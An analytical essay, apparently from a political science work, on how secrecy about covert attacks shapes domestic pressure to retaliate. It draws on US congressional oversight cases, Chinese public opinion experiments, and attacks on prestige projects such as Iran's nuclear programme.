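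A British government can find it much harder to use force openly than secretly. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272 and dropped the plan. Political convention, rather than law, called for the vote, and Theresa May bombed Syrian targets in 2018 without holding one first. Still, the 2013 debate clearly prevented an open attack, and a secret operation would not have needed the vote.

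### Why attention matters more than rules

Formal rules may matter less than whether legislators are paying attention. Nedal and Schramm tested this with about 1.8 million speeches made in Congress between 1945 and 1991. They used software to find speeches about intelligence and sort them by topic. They then compared the share of each year's speeches that concerned intelligence oversight with the number of covert attempts at regime change that the United States began.

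When attention was high (90th percentile), the estimated probability of a new operation against a given country was less than a third of its level when attention was low (10th percentile). Covert operations declined in the late 1960s and early 1970s, before Congress passed its main reforms, and increased again in the 1980s, when many of the rules were still in force. Rules alone do not easily explain either change.

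The statistics cover only about four decades, and attention rose in the same years in which Americans grew tired of the Vietnam War and relations with Moscow improved. Both changes might have reduced covert action regardless of what Congress discussed. Closer scrutiny might also have led officials to leave fewer records, which would leave some operations out of the count.

*Secret but Constrained* (Smith 2019) also challenges the assumption that secrecy lets presidents escape opposition from political elites. According to Nedal and Schramm's summary, presidents before the reforms of the 1970s were less likely to start covert operations when the opposing party controlled Congress, but party control mattered little afterwards. Nedal and Schramm find no significant effect of divided government in their own models, and add that Eisenhower used covert regime change freely while Democrats controlled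 both houses. The two studies disagree about who restrained presidents, but neither supports the idea that secrecy removed domestic politics from the decision.

The danger of publicity can obstruct a covert operation even when legislators support it. In April 1979, months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, some members of the congressional intelligence committees wanted President Carter to do more for Afghan rebels. At a White House meeting, a senior diplomat warned that briefing seven committees, as the law then required, would probably expose the American role. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, replied that by that logic they should undertake no covert activity at all. The officials instead looked for a way, within the letter of the law, to delay the briefings until the operation was under way.

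Carter's officials also worried about what legislators would do with news of Soviet actions. In September 1979 Senator Frank Church, an ally of Carter, announced that there was a Soviet brigade in Cuba and demanded its withdrawal, which badly damaged the chances of an arms control treaty in the Senate. The following month Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs, recommended caution in sharing intelligence about Soviet forces in Afghanistan. He feared that a leak or a legislator's statement could "put us right back in another US-Soviet confrontation". This is unusually direct evidence for the domestic explanation of restraint, because an official wanted to keep a rival's conduct quiet in case publicity forced the government to act, even though the Soviet Union had not attacked the United States.

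Nedal and Schramm did not find that officials generally treated public opinion as an independent constraint on covert action. A survey in December 1974, at the height of the CIA controversies, found the public divided and somewhat apathetic. This agrees with Myrick's results and means the attacking government's main problem at home has usually been a few legislators with access to secrets and a public platform.

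### Nicaragua

The fight over Nicaragua shows that Congress can restrict a covert operation after it leaks, but that a determined administration can get around the restrictions. In the early 1980s the CIA supported the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. Congress responded with the first Boland Amendment, named after the Democrat Edward Boland, which prohibited aid intended to overthrow the government. The House passed it 411 to 0. The Reagan administration denied that it wanted to overthrow the Sandinistas and said it was stopping weapons bound for El Salvador and Honduras.

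That explanation became harder to sustain in 1984, when news broke that the United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours. Reagan had authorised the mining without notifying the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its chairman, Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican who did not oppose covert action, became the mining's most prominent critic in Congress. Congress then passed a second Boland Amendment, which banned support for paramilitary operations in Nicaragua whatever their stated purpose.

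The administration thus lost its funding because the mining was exposed, but Congress was reacting only partly to the harm done to Nicaragua. Legislators had already restricted the programme before the mining, and Goldwater objected that the committee had not been notified. If Reagan had briefed the committee in time, the mining might have caused less trouble in Congress, though some members would probably have tried to stop it.

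Congressional opposition pushed part of the administration into deeper secrecy. After Congress banned funding for the Contras, White House officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to keep supplying them. The resulting Iran-Contra scandal led to televised hearings in 1987 and the indictment of senior officials.

By 1985 hardly anyone believed the official denials, so the Reagan administration campaigned publicly for the Contras. In February 1986 Reagan asked for 100 million dollars in open military assistance, and by August both houses had approved it in close votes. In this case, secrecy had denied the president the advantage of arguing for the policy in public.

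### The price of open force

In 1989 President George H. W. Bush wanted to remove Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega. Administration officials complained that the Senate Intelligence Committee's "micromanagement" and strict reading of the rules on assassination had prevented successive covert plans. That December, Panamanian troops killed an American serviceman and Bush ordered an invasion, which the administration had planned without consulting Congress. Opposition in Congress was muted. Myrick cites polls in which average support for intervening rose from 32 per cent before the invasion to 82.5 per cent shortly after it succeeded.

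These cases weaken the assumption that an open attack always does leaders more political damage at home than a secret one. A quick, successful attack may even be popular, and legislators are reluctant to criticise an attack while troops are in danger.

Two recent disputes suggest that a government faces modest but real opposition at home when it acknowledges an attack. In June 2025 American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump announced the raid within hours. Senator Tim Kaine forced a vote under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that lets Congress try to end military action it has not authorised. The Senate rejected Kaine's measure by 53 votes to 47, less than a week after the raid.

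Trump came closer to losing in January 2026, after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Five Republican senators joined the Democrats in voting 52 to 47 to advance a resolution against further military action. Two of the five changed sides within a week, after the administration assured them that it had no troops in Venezuela, and Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to block the measure. Congress could challenge Trump in this way only because it knew about the attack, and the challenge led to a public quarrel within his party and the assurance about troops.

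Congress has also made it easier for presidents to start using force openly. Preble quotes Gene Healy's complaint that three presidents in a row stretched the 2001 law authorising force against those behind the September 11 attacks, until it covered air strikes and ground operations in many countries. A president who can cite an old law faces less debate over using force openly, so there is less debate for secrecy to avoid.

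### Whether secrecy makes attacks more frequent

If secrecy calms the target, it also makes attacking safer. A government that acts secretly can expect less retaliation from abroad as well as less trouble at home, so two reasons for caution weaken together. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a government attacks if

b > h + vD

Here b is the benefit the attacking government expects from the attack, and h is the harm it expects from retaliation. D is the domestic penalty for the attack, and v is the probability that people who can impose this penalty find out about the attack. All the numbers below are invented, including b = 3.5 and D = 3.

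| Type of attack | h | v | Expected cost, h + vD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 | 1 | 6.0 | No attack |
| Secret from the target's public only | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | No attack |
| Secret from the attacker's critics only | 3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | No attack |
| Secret from both | 1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | Attack |

In this example, either form of secrecy alone leaves the government too cautious to attack, but the two together make an attack worthwhile. Effective oversight could therefore prevent the attack by keeping v high, even if the target's public would never have learned of it.

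More attacks do not necessarily mean more war. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government would carry out two open attacks in a decade, each with a 50 per cent chance of provoking an armed response. The expected number of responses would be one. If secrecy cut that chance to 10 per cent, the government could carry out ten secret attacks before the expected number reached one. But the target would have suffered five times as many attacks, each of which might kill someone or damage something valuable, so counting only retaliation would make secrecy look more peaceful than it is.

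The history of American covert action offers some support for the worry. Presidents used covert regime change most in the 1950s and 1960s, when Congress asked few questions, and least in the mid-to-late 1970s, when it asked many. Myrick also cites research by Michael Joseph and Michael Poznansky, who found that the United States avoids covert operations in countries with dense communication networks, where exposure is more likely, so confidence that an operation will stay secret presumably makes the government more willing to launch it.

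The strongest reply is that a president who cannot act secretly may act openly and do more damage. Panama fits this argument because the United States invaded after its covert plans failed. In Angola in the mid-1970s, however, pressure from Congress limited the CIA's intervention in the civil war even before legislators banned it, and the United States did not send an army instead. The difference may be how much the president wanted to win. Oversight is probably more likely to prevent an attack when leaders care too little about the outcome to fight openly for it. Preble considers the interventions that Carson and O'Rourke studied peripheral to the states that carried them out, but O'Rourke argues that governments try to replace foreign regimes to make themselves and their allies more secure.

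Preble argues that concealment virtually guarantees that the United States will keep interfering abroad, and that policy might improve if more people could debate it. The secret air war in Korea partly supports this criticism. American silence about the Soviet pilots may have spared Truman from demands for a wider war. But Preble also quotes a State Department memo of the time that recommended leaving the government free to take limited military action against Soviet forces without a formal declaration of war from Congress. Because the public did not know that Americans were already fighting Soviet pilots, it could neither demand escalation nor object to such action.

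## Whether the mechanism works in autocracies

Some autocrats may need attackers to keep their attacks secret more than elected leaders do, even though censorship seems to make that secrecy unnecessary. A government that controls newspapers, television and the internet can hide even an open attack from its citizens, or call it an accident, and then do nothing about it. But a ruling party that justifies its power by having made the nation strong looks fraudulent if a foreign state bombs the country and goes unpunished, and its leaders can lose more than an election if people turn against them.

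These two expectations concern different terms of the earlier model, in which a leader retaliates if g + qK > c. Censorship lowers q, the share of the public that knows of the attack and blames the attacker. Nationalism raises K, the domestic penalty for inaction. Let a be the share of the public that would know under a free press, and z the proportion of those people from whom the censors keep the news. Then

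q = (1 − z)a

With the invented values used earlier for a widely known attack (g = 2, c = 5, a = 0.8) and K = 6, the leader can hold back if the censors keep the news from at least 37.5 per cent of the people who would otherwise have heard it. If a nationalist public would punish inaction twice as severely (K = 12), the censors must keep it from about 69 per cent. An autocrat with good enough censors can therefore have more to fear from the public than an elected leader does and still need the attacker's secrecy less.

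Most of the evidence comes from China, where surveys are easier to conduct than in other non-democracies, according to Li and Chen's *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (2018).

### Which autocrats have somebody to answer to

Jessica Weeks, who doubted that secrecy is safe for elected leaders, argued in 2008 that some autocrats face audience costs too. Li and Chen summarise her argument as having three conditions: the domestic audience must have a way to punish the leader, it must dislike backing down, and outsiders must be able to see that both are true. The third condition matters when a leader wants a foreign rival to take a threat seriously. The claim about secrecy needs only the first two, because a leader can fear a punishment that no foreigner knows about.

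Weeks argues that the people who can punish an autocrat are mainly elites, such as party leaders, ministers and generals. In many single-party states, these elites are independent enough to act together against the leader. In a personal dictatorship such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the ruler controls their careers and the security services watch them, so they can do very little. Using a dataset of militarised disputes, Weeks found that threats from single-party states were about as likely to meet a military response as threats from democracies.

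These insiders learn of an attack through official channels, so neither the attacker's secrecy nor censorship protects an autocrat from them. They may also be more hawkish than the public. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, examined five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites. Attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall, and internet users and elites were even more inclined to want the government to rely on military strength.

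Secrecy should also matter little to a dictator whom nobody can remove, since the decision depends on the dictator's own view of the gains and risks. It should matter most to an autocrat who is secure among the elite but fears mass protest. China may have moved in that direction. Xi Jinping abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has since removed many senior generals, so evidence from earlier decades, when leadership was more collective, may overstate how much insiders constrain him.

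### Belgrade in 1999 and Hainan in 2001

The Chinese government has handled public anger in opposite ways. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The American government said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office, but many Chinese people did not believe this. Large crowds protested in Beijing and other cities. The authorities provided buses for students, and Vice President Hu Jintao endorsed lawful protests on television while warning against extreme behaviour. Protesters threw stones at the American embassy, where the ambassador was stuck for several days, and burned the consul's residence in Chengdu.

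On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. This time the authorities prevented street protests. They released the crew after the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

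*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) uses two crises between the United States and China to explain what a foreign government can learn from an autocrat's decision to allow or repress nationalist protests. Protests are risky to allow and politically damaging to repress. A government that allows them makes it harder for itself to offer concessions, which shows that it means to stand firm. Weiss extends the argument to the years 1978–2012 in the book *Powerful Patriots*. ChinaFile's summary of the book adds that repressing protests reassures the other side, because the government has accepted political damage at home to keep its diplomatic options open.

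The two cases show that an autocrat can still limit public pressure when censorship is impossible. Chinese citizens knew about the collision in 2001, but the police kept them from gathering, so the leaders could settle the dispute without a crowd outside the American embassy. Under an elected government, public knowledge leads more directly to public pressure. The cases cannot show what effect secrecy would have had, because the public knew about both incidents and the American role in them.

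Even the Belgrade protests did not lead to armed retaliation. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights, and eventually accepted an apology and compensation. It was far weaker than the United States at the time, so its leaders had a strong reason for restraint whatever the crowds wanted. The United States also admitted dropping the bombs but denied that it meant to hit an embassy, which may have helped by giving Chinese leaders grounds to settle for an apology.

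Other differences could explain why Beijing allowed protests in 1999 and stopped them in 2001. In 2001 it was holding the crew and the plane, so it had less need for protests to strengthen its bargaining position. It was also close to joining the World Trade Organization and was bidding for the 2008 Olympic Games.

### What Chinese citizens punish

Survey experiments suggest that Chinese citizens disapprove when their government backs down, though perhaps less than Americans do. In 2014, Li and Chen repeated Michael Tomz's American experiment on audience costs with 3,261 Chinese adults. Participants read that one country had invaded another. In one version China stayed out, and in the others it threatened or used force and then backed down. Compared with staying out, an empty verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 percentage points, against 16 in the American study. When Chinese soldiers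 had died before China backed down, the increase was 13 points, against 32 in the American study.

Most of the extra disapproval after an empty threat came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. Chinese leaders therefore seem to have a loyal core of supporters who do not mind a retreat, and more freedom to back down than an American president has.

Li and Chen also found that backing down raised disapproval by 11 points among people outside the Communist Party but by only 6 among members. They take this as a reason to doubt that regime insiders are the ones who hold leaders to account. The evidence for this is weak, because the sample included 846 party members, which gives the 5-point gap a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and because ordinary members are not the generals and ministers Weeks had in mind.

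These results concern broken promises. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, come closest to testing whether citizens also punish a government that made no promise but failed to respond. They ran two survey experiments in China and a quasi-experiment on American naval patrols in the South China Sea. The quasi-experiment used a real event in place of random assignment. Leaders who invoked a foreign provocation faced more disapproval if they then failed to act tough, whether the provocation was real, exaggerated, remembered or hypothetical.

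The result supports the domestic explanation in an autocracy, because it implies that drawing attention to an attack hurts the government politically. A Chinese government that intends to do nothing about a sabotaged laboratory is better off not mentioning the sabotage. The result also contradicts the common idea that a foreign provocation automatically rallies people behind their leaders.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that are not followed by action. A government that cannot avoid discussing an exposed attack could therefore denounce it and warn of unspecified consequences without acting.

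Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success, and when it emphasised a shared history of injustice by foreign powers. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the penalty that Dafoe and colleagues found for invoking remembered provocations. People may identify with their government when reminded of an old injustice, but ask what it will do in response when reminded of a specific provocation.

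Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested several ways to sell a retreat. Their 2015 experiment described a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan in which China's leader makes concessions. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader did one of the following:

- threatened economic sanctions in place of force
- appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development
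- accepted mediation by the United Nations

Approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, American efforts to make a crisis more damaging could leave them less able to back down. This gives an attacker a reason to act secretly, because a leader can present restraint after an unclaimed attack as a free choice, while restraint after an open American strike looks like giving in to the United States.

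A different experiment seems to show that information about Western military aid makes the Chinese public more cautious. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024), in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, gave excerpts from Chinese state news reports to 4,008 people in June 2022 and another 3,193 in June 2023. Reading about the Russian invasion raised support for using force against Taiwan by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Adding information about Western military aid to Ukraine reduced that effect, particularly on support for an outright invasion.

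The difference probably depends on whom the foreign power was opposing. People who read about aid to Ukraine learned something about how much harm a war might do, and nobody had asked China to back down. In the Japanese scenario, China was already in a dispute and its leader gave in to a threat. An attack on Chinese soil is more like the Japanese scenario.

Discontent at home does not appear to make people favor a more aggressive foreign policy. In *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, Alkon and Logan (2025) used multimedia material in a survey to remind Chinese citizens of the coronavirus or the economic slowdown. These reminders had strong direct effects, but across hundreds of statistical specifications and subgroups, the study found no evidence that domestic conditions changed foreign policy preferences. If so, a recession would not by itself increase the number of people demanding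 revenge. Leaders might still fear those people more during a recession, because a nationalist protest could attract others who are angry about jobs.

### Whether the answers are honest

People in an autocracy may hide what they think, which scholars call preference falsification. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) describes respondents who treat a survey as an exam with a correct answer, or who do not know whether the government will see what they write.

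Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. People in one group read a list of, for example, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in another group do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I support Xi Jinping". Nobody reveals their view of any single statement, but the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.50 and 2.17, that share is 67 per cent. In a study that Truex cites, about 95 per cent of people expressed support for Xi when asked directly, but a list experiment put support at only 65 to 70 per cent. Other studies have found a much smaller gap or none.

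Random assignment reduces this distortion in experiments on retaliation but does not eliminate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of people truly disapprove when their government stays out of a crisis and 50 per cent when it backs down. If a quarter of the critics in each group pretend to be neutral, the survey will show 22.5 and 37.5 per cent, a difference of 15 points instead of the true 20. Fear of criticising the government would therefore make the public look more forgiving than it is.

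On questions about war, a wish to sound patriotic would make people seem more hawkish than they are. In Li and Chen's first two surveys, about 41 per cent of participants disapproved of what the government had done, so many were willing to criticise it in a hypothetical crisis. The participants were mostly young, urban and well educated, as is usual in online surveys in China. They may not represent the country, but they are the people whose posts the censors read. More than half of those who disapproved in the first survey said they would forward relevant posts, and another 23 per cent said they would write their own.

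How hawkish the Chinese public appears also depends on the survey question. China Focus (2025) reports that 79.7 per cent supported maintaining the government's border claims with India even at the risk of conflict. But in a survey of more than 2,000 people that Truex describes, 55 per cent considered armed unification with Taiwan acceptable, and the same share considered the status quo acceptable. About half the participants endorsed both forceful and peaceful options. A government could probably get such a public to accept either retaliation or restraint.

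Leaders have to judge public opinion from the same unreliable signals. Elected leaders often misjudge their publics even with free polls and a free press. An autocrat who has made criticism dangerous may hear mainly from the loudest nationalists online, whose anger the censors tolerate, and so overestimate the public's demand for revenge.

### Whether leaders feign the pressure

Chinese diplomats often tell foreign governments that public opinion prevents them from compromising. They have reason to exaggerate, and the state can produce the anger they cite. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes how official statements, prominent commentators and looser censorship direct public attention towards a dispute. In May 2012, during a standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, threatening editorials set off many online calls for war. The Philippines soon returned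 to negotiations, and China ended up in control of the shoal.

Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, use a formal model to show why public pressure can be partly staged and still be informative. Their autocrat uses control of the media to persuade citizens to join protests against a foreign enemy. Larger protests are more likely to turn against the regime. As an invented example, suppose that such a turn would mean a loss of 100 for the government, and that the chance is 1 per cent for a small protest and 5 per cent for a large one, giving expected losses of 1 and 5. A government that expects to gain 3 from looking resolute will allow only the small protest, while one that expects to gain 8 could allow the large one. A large protest is therefore stronger evidence of the government's determination, even if officials helped to organise it.

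Public pressure that a government stages can also become real. Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, finds that the Chinese state can mobilise nationalism behind hawkish policies in favourable circumstances such as territorial disputes, but that blind patriotism and passive loyalty do not fully explain public opinion. Before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Chinese officials and state media had warned of dire consequences for months. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, recount that one editor raised the possibility of shooting down her plane. Aksoy and colleagues note that when the plane landed safely, Chinese citizens expressed anger at the military's inadequate response. China then held unprecedented exercises around the island. It may have planned them anyway, but the government's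 warnings had created much of the public's disappointment.

Andrew Chubb studied how people in other countries interpret Chinese anger. The Asia Society experiment was run in 2022 in 11 countries and territories around China. Participants first read about an accidental clash with China that both governments were handling in secret. They then learned that Beijing had made the crisis public, with an official threat, a wave of online warmongering or street protests. More than a third changed their view of what their own government should do, and more of them became hawkish than dovish. Many also thought China was less likely to use force than before. Vietnamese participants tended to see online nationalism as a bluff and street protests as a credible sign of resolve, as the model would predict.

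The experiment had no group that answered the questions twice without hearing any news, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. But Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, found a similar hardening among 799 international affairs experts in nine countries and territories. Publicity made them think China was more likely to use force and less likely to back down, and made them more inclined to approve a military response. Experts took Chinese opinion more seriously as a sign of resolve than ordinary citizens had.

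In a 2026 study of 13,051 people in the same 11 places, Chubb and colleagues also found that those who disliked China tended to think it more resolved. The people most likely to believe in China's determination may therefore be the least willing to compromise with it. The finding is a correlation, and the belief that China is ready to fight could itself cause the dislike.

Carson argued that secrecy keeps the public quiet in both countries. Chubb's findings support this for the rival country, where citizens and government advisers become more hawkish when an autocrat publicises a crisis, even as a bluff.

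### What the attacker's secrecy adds to censorship

Two crises on China's border with India show that official publicity can have little to do with the harm done. In 2017 Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project on land that China and Bhutan both claim. Nobody died, but Asia Society counts more than 20 official Chinese statements during the 72-day standoff, including a warning that the public's patience was "running short". In June 2020 soldiers from both countries died in hand-to-hand fighting in the Galwan Valley, and Beijing tried to minimise public knowledge of the crisis. Eight months later it acknowledged four Chinese deaths, and a court then jailed a blogger who had suggested the true number was higher.

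India had not hidden its role in the fighting, so the Chinese government used censorship to keep from its public what a covert attacker would have concealed, even as Indian newspapers covered the clash intensively. The delay may also have reduced public pressure to retaliate, if Chinese citizens resemble the Americans who became less willing to retaliate when attribution took a long time. Asia Society suggests that Beijing was responding partly to the strength of nationalist feeling in India, so fear of its own public may not have been the only motive.

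Censorship is harder when the attacker publicly claims the attack. In April 2022 Ukraine announced that its missiles had hit the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia said that a fire had set off ammunition on board and that the ship had sunk in a storm while under tow. The parents of missing conscripts soon began asking on social media what had happened to their sons. The case shows how relatives can undermine a false official story, but it cannot show whether the story prevented retaliation, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

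An autocrat who hides an attack therefore also risks the penalty for a leak, which the earlier model set at an invented 10. If e is the chance that citizens discover the truth, the leader's loss from doing nothing becomes

g + (1 − z)aK + 10e

The table again uses invented values, with g = 2, K = 6 and c = 5.

| Situation | a | z | e | Loss from doing nothing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
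| Open attack, free press | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | Retaliates |
| Open attack, censors likely to fail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 | Retaliates |
| Open attack, censors likely to succeed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.5 | Holds back |
| Secret attack, censored | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.6 | Holds back |

If the censors are likely to hide the attack from the public, the leader holds back whether or not the attacker keeps quiet. The attacker's secrecy changes the decision only when the censors would otherwise probably fail. They are more likely to fail if the attack kills people whose families will ask questions, if it causes an explosion that residents can film, or if many citizens can read foreign news. An attacker who says nothing gives foreign journalists less to report and makes an official story about an accident easier to believe. But silence does not hide a burning building or stop an official from leaking.

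Secrecy also gives an autocrat more control over what happens after an attack. Where censorship is effective, the leader can usually decide whether the public hears about the attack, and can show the evidence on every channel if he or she wants to retaliate.

The Israeli air strike on Syria's reactor in 2007 suggests that attackers expect silence to influence a dictator. President Bashar al-Assad controlled the Syrian press and could have hidden the strike without Israel's help. Elliott Abrams, who then worked on Middle East policy in the White House, later recalled that the Israelis thought public discussion of the strike might force Assad to respond to the humiliation, while silence might allow him to do nothing. The Israelis could have thought this without believing that Assad feared ordinary Syrians, because his censors could not have kept an Israeli announcement from Syrian officers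 or other Arab governments.

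## National pride in strategic technology and reactions to setbacks

The Israelis who feared humiliating Assad assumed that his government valued the reactor for more than its concrete and equipment. If other prestige projects are similar, a leader who ignores an attack on one should suffer more politically at home than a leader who ignores an attack on an ordinary factory of the same value. The evidence for this is weak. People become more willing to fight after a hostile act, but deaths seem to upset them more than damage to a programme does, and wounded pride often leads them to want a bigger programme rather than revenge.

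The earlier model can show how much pride would have to matter if the penalty for inaction, K, is split into m, the penalty for ignoring an attack on an ordinary site of equal value, and h, the extra penalty because the site was a source of pride. With the invented values for a widely known attack (g = 2, q = 0.8, c = 5), the leader retaliates if m + h is more than 3.75. If m is 3, the leader ignores an attack on a factory but retaliates for an attack on a prestige project with an h of 1.

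To measure h, researchers could ask people about two equally damaging attacks, only one of them on a prized programme. No published survey appears to have included this comparison, so the evidence must come from experiments on honour in general and from real setbacks.

### How lost status could lead to revenge

A country's status is its rank in the eyes of others. A space programme or a uranium enrichment plant can raise that status by showing what the country's engineers can do. An attacker who wrecks such a project is deliberately lowering the country's status, which is why the loss can feel humiliating as well as expensive.

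*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) gives two reasons why people might want to hit back after an attack. One is reputation, since a country that lets an attack pass may invite others. The other is honour, the feeling that a self-respecting nation must answer an insult whether or not this deters anyone. The two are hard to separate, because a country known for caring about its honour also deters attackers.

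A review of historical cases concludes that incidents provoke people most when they are aggressive, damaging, disrespectful, explicit, public, intentional and deadly, and when nobody apologises. Secret sabotage of an empty laboratory has few of these features. But the review mostly covers incidents that were followed by war or public anger, so it provides little evidence of how often similar incidents were followed by neither.

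Revenge also repairs only part of the damage to a technology programme. A missile strike on the attacker shows that a country is willing to fight, but not that its engineers are competent. Rebuilding the programme shows their competence, so people who care mainly about technical standing may want money for the programme more than they want a war.

### The provocation experiments

In February 2016, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang gave 1,761 Americans, recruited online, a scenario in which China disputes the right of the United States to conduct military operations in the East China Sea. One group read only this background. Each of the other four also read about one incident:

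- China deliberately shoots down an American plane, killing the pilot.
- A Chinese plane makes several dangerously close passes and hits an American plane on the third, killing the American pilot.
- A Chinese plane makes the same passes and narrowly misses.
- An American pilot dies when a plane crashes in a storm during a routine patrol.

Participants then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims. The table compares the groups.

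| Comparison | Willing to use force | Willing to bear some economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| No incident → deliberate attack | 40% → 64% | 57% → 66% |
| Near miss → fatal collision | 46% → 58% | 58% → 66% |
| No incident → fatal crash in a storm | No significant change | No significant change |

The deliberate attack also raised the share willing to accept at least a low risk of war from 42 to 58 per cent. However, it made participants think China's intentions were more aggressive, so some may have been reacting to a greater threat rather than to an insult. Comparing the near miss with the collision largely avoids this problem, because the Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both and only luck differs. Participants judged China's intentions and military strength no differently in the two versions, yet support for force was 12 points higher after the collision.

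The storm had no such effect, although the United States also lost a pilot and a plane in it. This supports the claim about secrecy. If people believe that an electrical fault destroyed their national laboratory, the loss alone should not make them want to fight anyone.

Dafoe and colleagues also asked participants what mattered to them when they decided how far to go. Avoiding a conflict that could cost lives mattered most overall. The attack and the collision made people care more about punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less about the risk of war. There was weaker evidence that these events made people care more about America's reputation.

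An American died in every version of the experiment that raised support for force, so the results cannot show how people react when an attacker destroys only equipment. That difference seemed to matter in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump called off a planned air strike and said that killing Iranians would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone was advanced, but few Americans had heard of it, so it was hardly a prestige project.

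### Sputnik and the alarm of elites

When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite on 4 October 1957, the United States lost status but no property. Sputnik was a small radio transmitter. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, Soviet engineers had switched to this simple design because a much larger satellite was late.

Ordinary Americans were calmer at first than politicians and newspapers. Early polls found little concern and much admiration for the Soviet achievement, and people worried more about the conflict over school segregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* recounts that the furor took several days to build, as opinion-makers tried to judge what the launch meant for national security. On 9 October President Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik posed "no additional threat to the United States".

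The press was less reassuring. According to *American Heritage*, experts told journalists, who told the public, that a country able to orbit a satellite could also fire a nuclear warhead at Washington. *Life* magazine published an article called "The Case for Being Panicky". Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and long-distance rockets.

This sequence fits Berinsky's argument that voters take their views on security from elites. But events also gave people reasons to change their minds. In November the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite carrying a dog, and in December an American rocket exploded on its launch pad. People could also believe that the Soviets were ahead without panicking.

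The United States did lose status abroad after Sputnik. Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance. The Globalist cites a Gallup poll that found lower American prestige in six of seven foreign cities. A 1959 assessment published by NASA described a revolutionary change in how the world judged Soviet power.

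Americans had no attack to avenge, and their government responded by spending money. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed a law to fund education in science and foreign languages. Democrats blamed Eisenhower for letting the country fall behind, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" in 1960. Wounded pride therefore hurt the president's party politically but created no demand for retaliation.

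### Covert attacks on Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is a clearer case of a prestige project under attack. The government has celebrated National Nuclear Technology Day every April since 2006 and presents uranium enrichment as a national right and a scientific achievement.

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but said Iranian experts had dealt with it. Iran did not respond with an armed attack. No poll appears to have asked Iranians about Stuxnet, so nobody knows how much public anger the government had to resist. The public saw no wreckage or funerals, and officials had good reason to play down the damage.

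Polls on nuclear weapons provide indirect evidence of how Iranians reacted to setbacks in the nuclear programme. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025), which draws on surveys by the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), reports that Iranians' views on what kind of nuclear programme to have were very stable from 2009 to March 2023. In 2022, 36 per cent wanted atomic bombs as well as nuclear power. Stuxnet, the killings of several nuclear scientists and explosions at the Natanz enrichment plant happened in those years without lasting growth in support for the bomb. This doesn't show that people were indifferent, because they could have wanted revenge without wanting nuclear weapons.

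The attackers' silence did not prevent suspicion either. In CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion At the Start of the Raisi Administration* (2021), 76 per cent of respondents thought the United States had known in advance about the Natanz explosions of July 2020. In response to another question, about whether the United States could have helped to prevent the explosions, 19 per cent of the whole sample volunteered that it had carried them out. However, the survey is a poor measure of whom Iranians blamed, because it did not ask about Israel and because 91 per cent also thought the United States had known in advance that Saddam Hussein would invade Iran in 1980.

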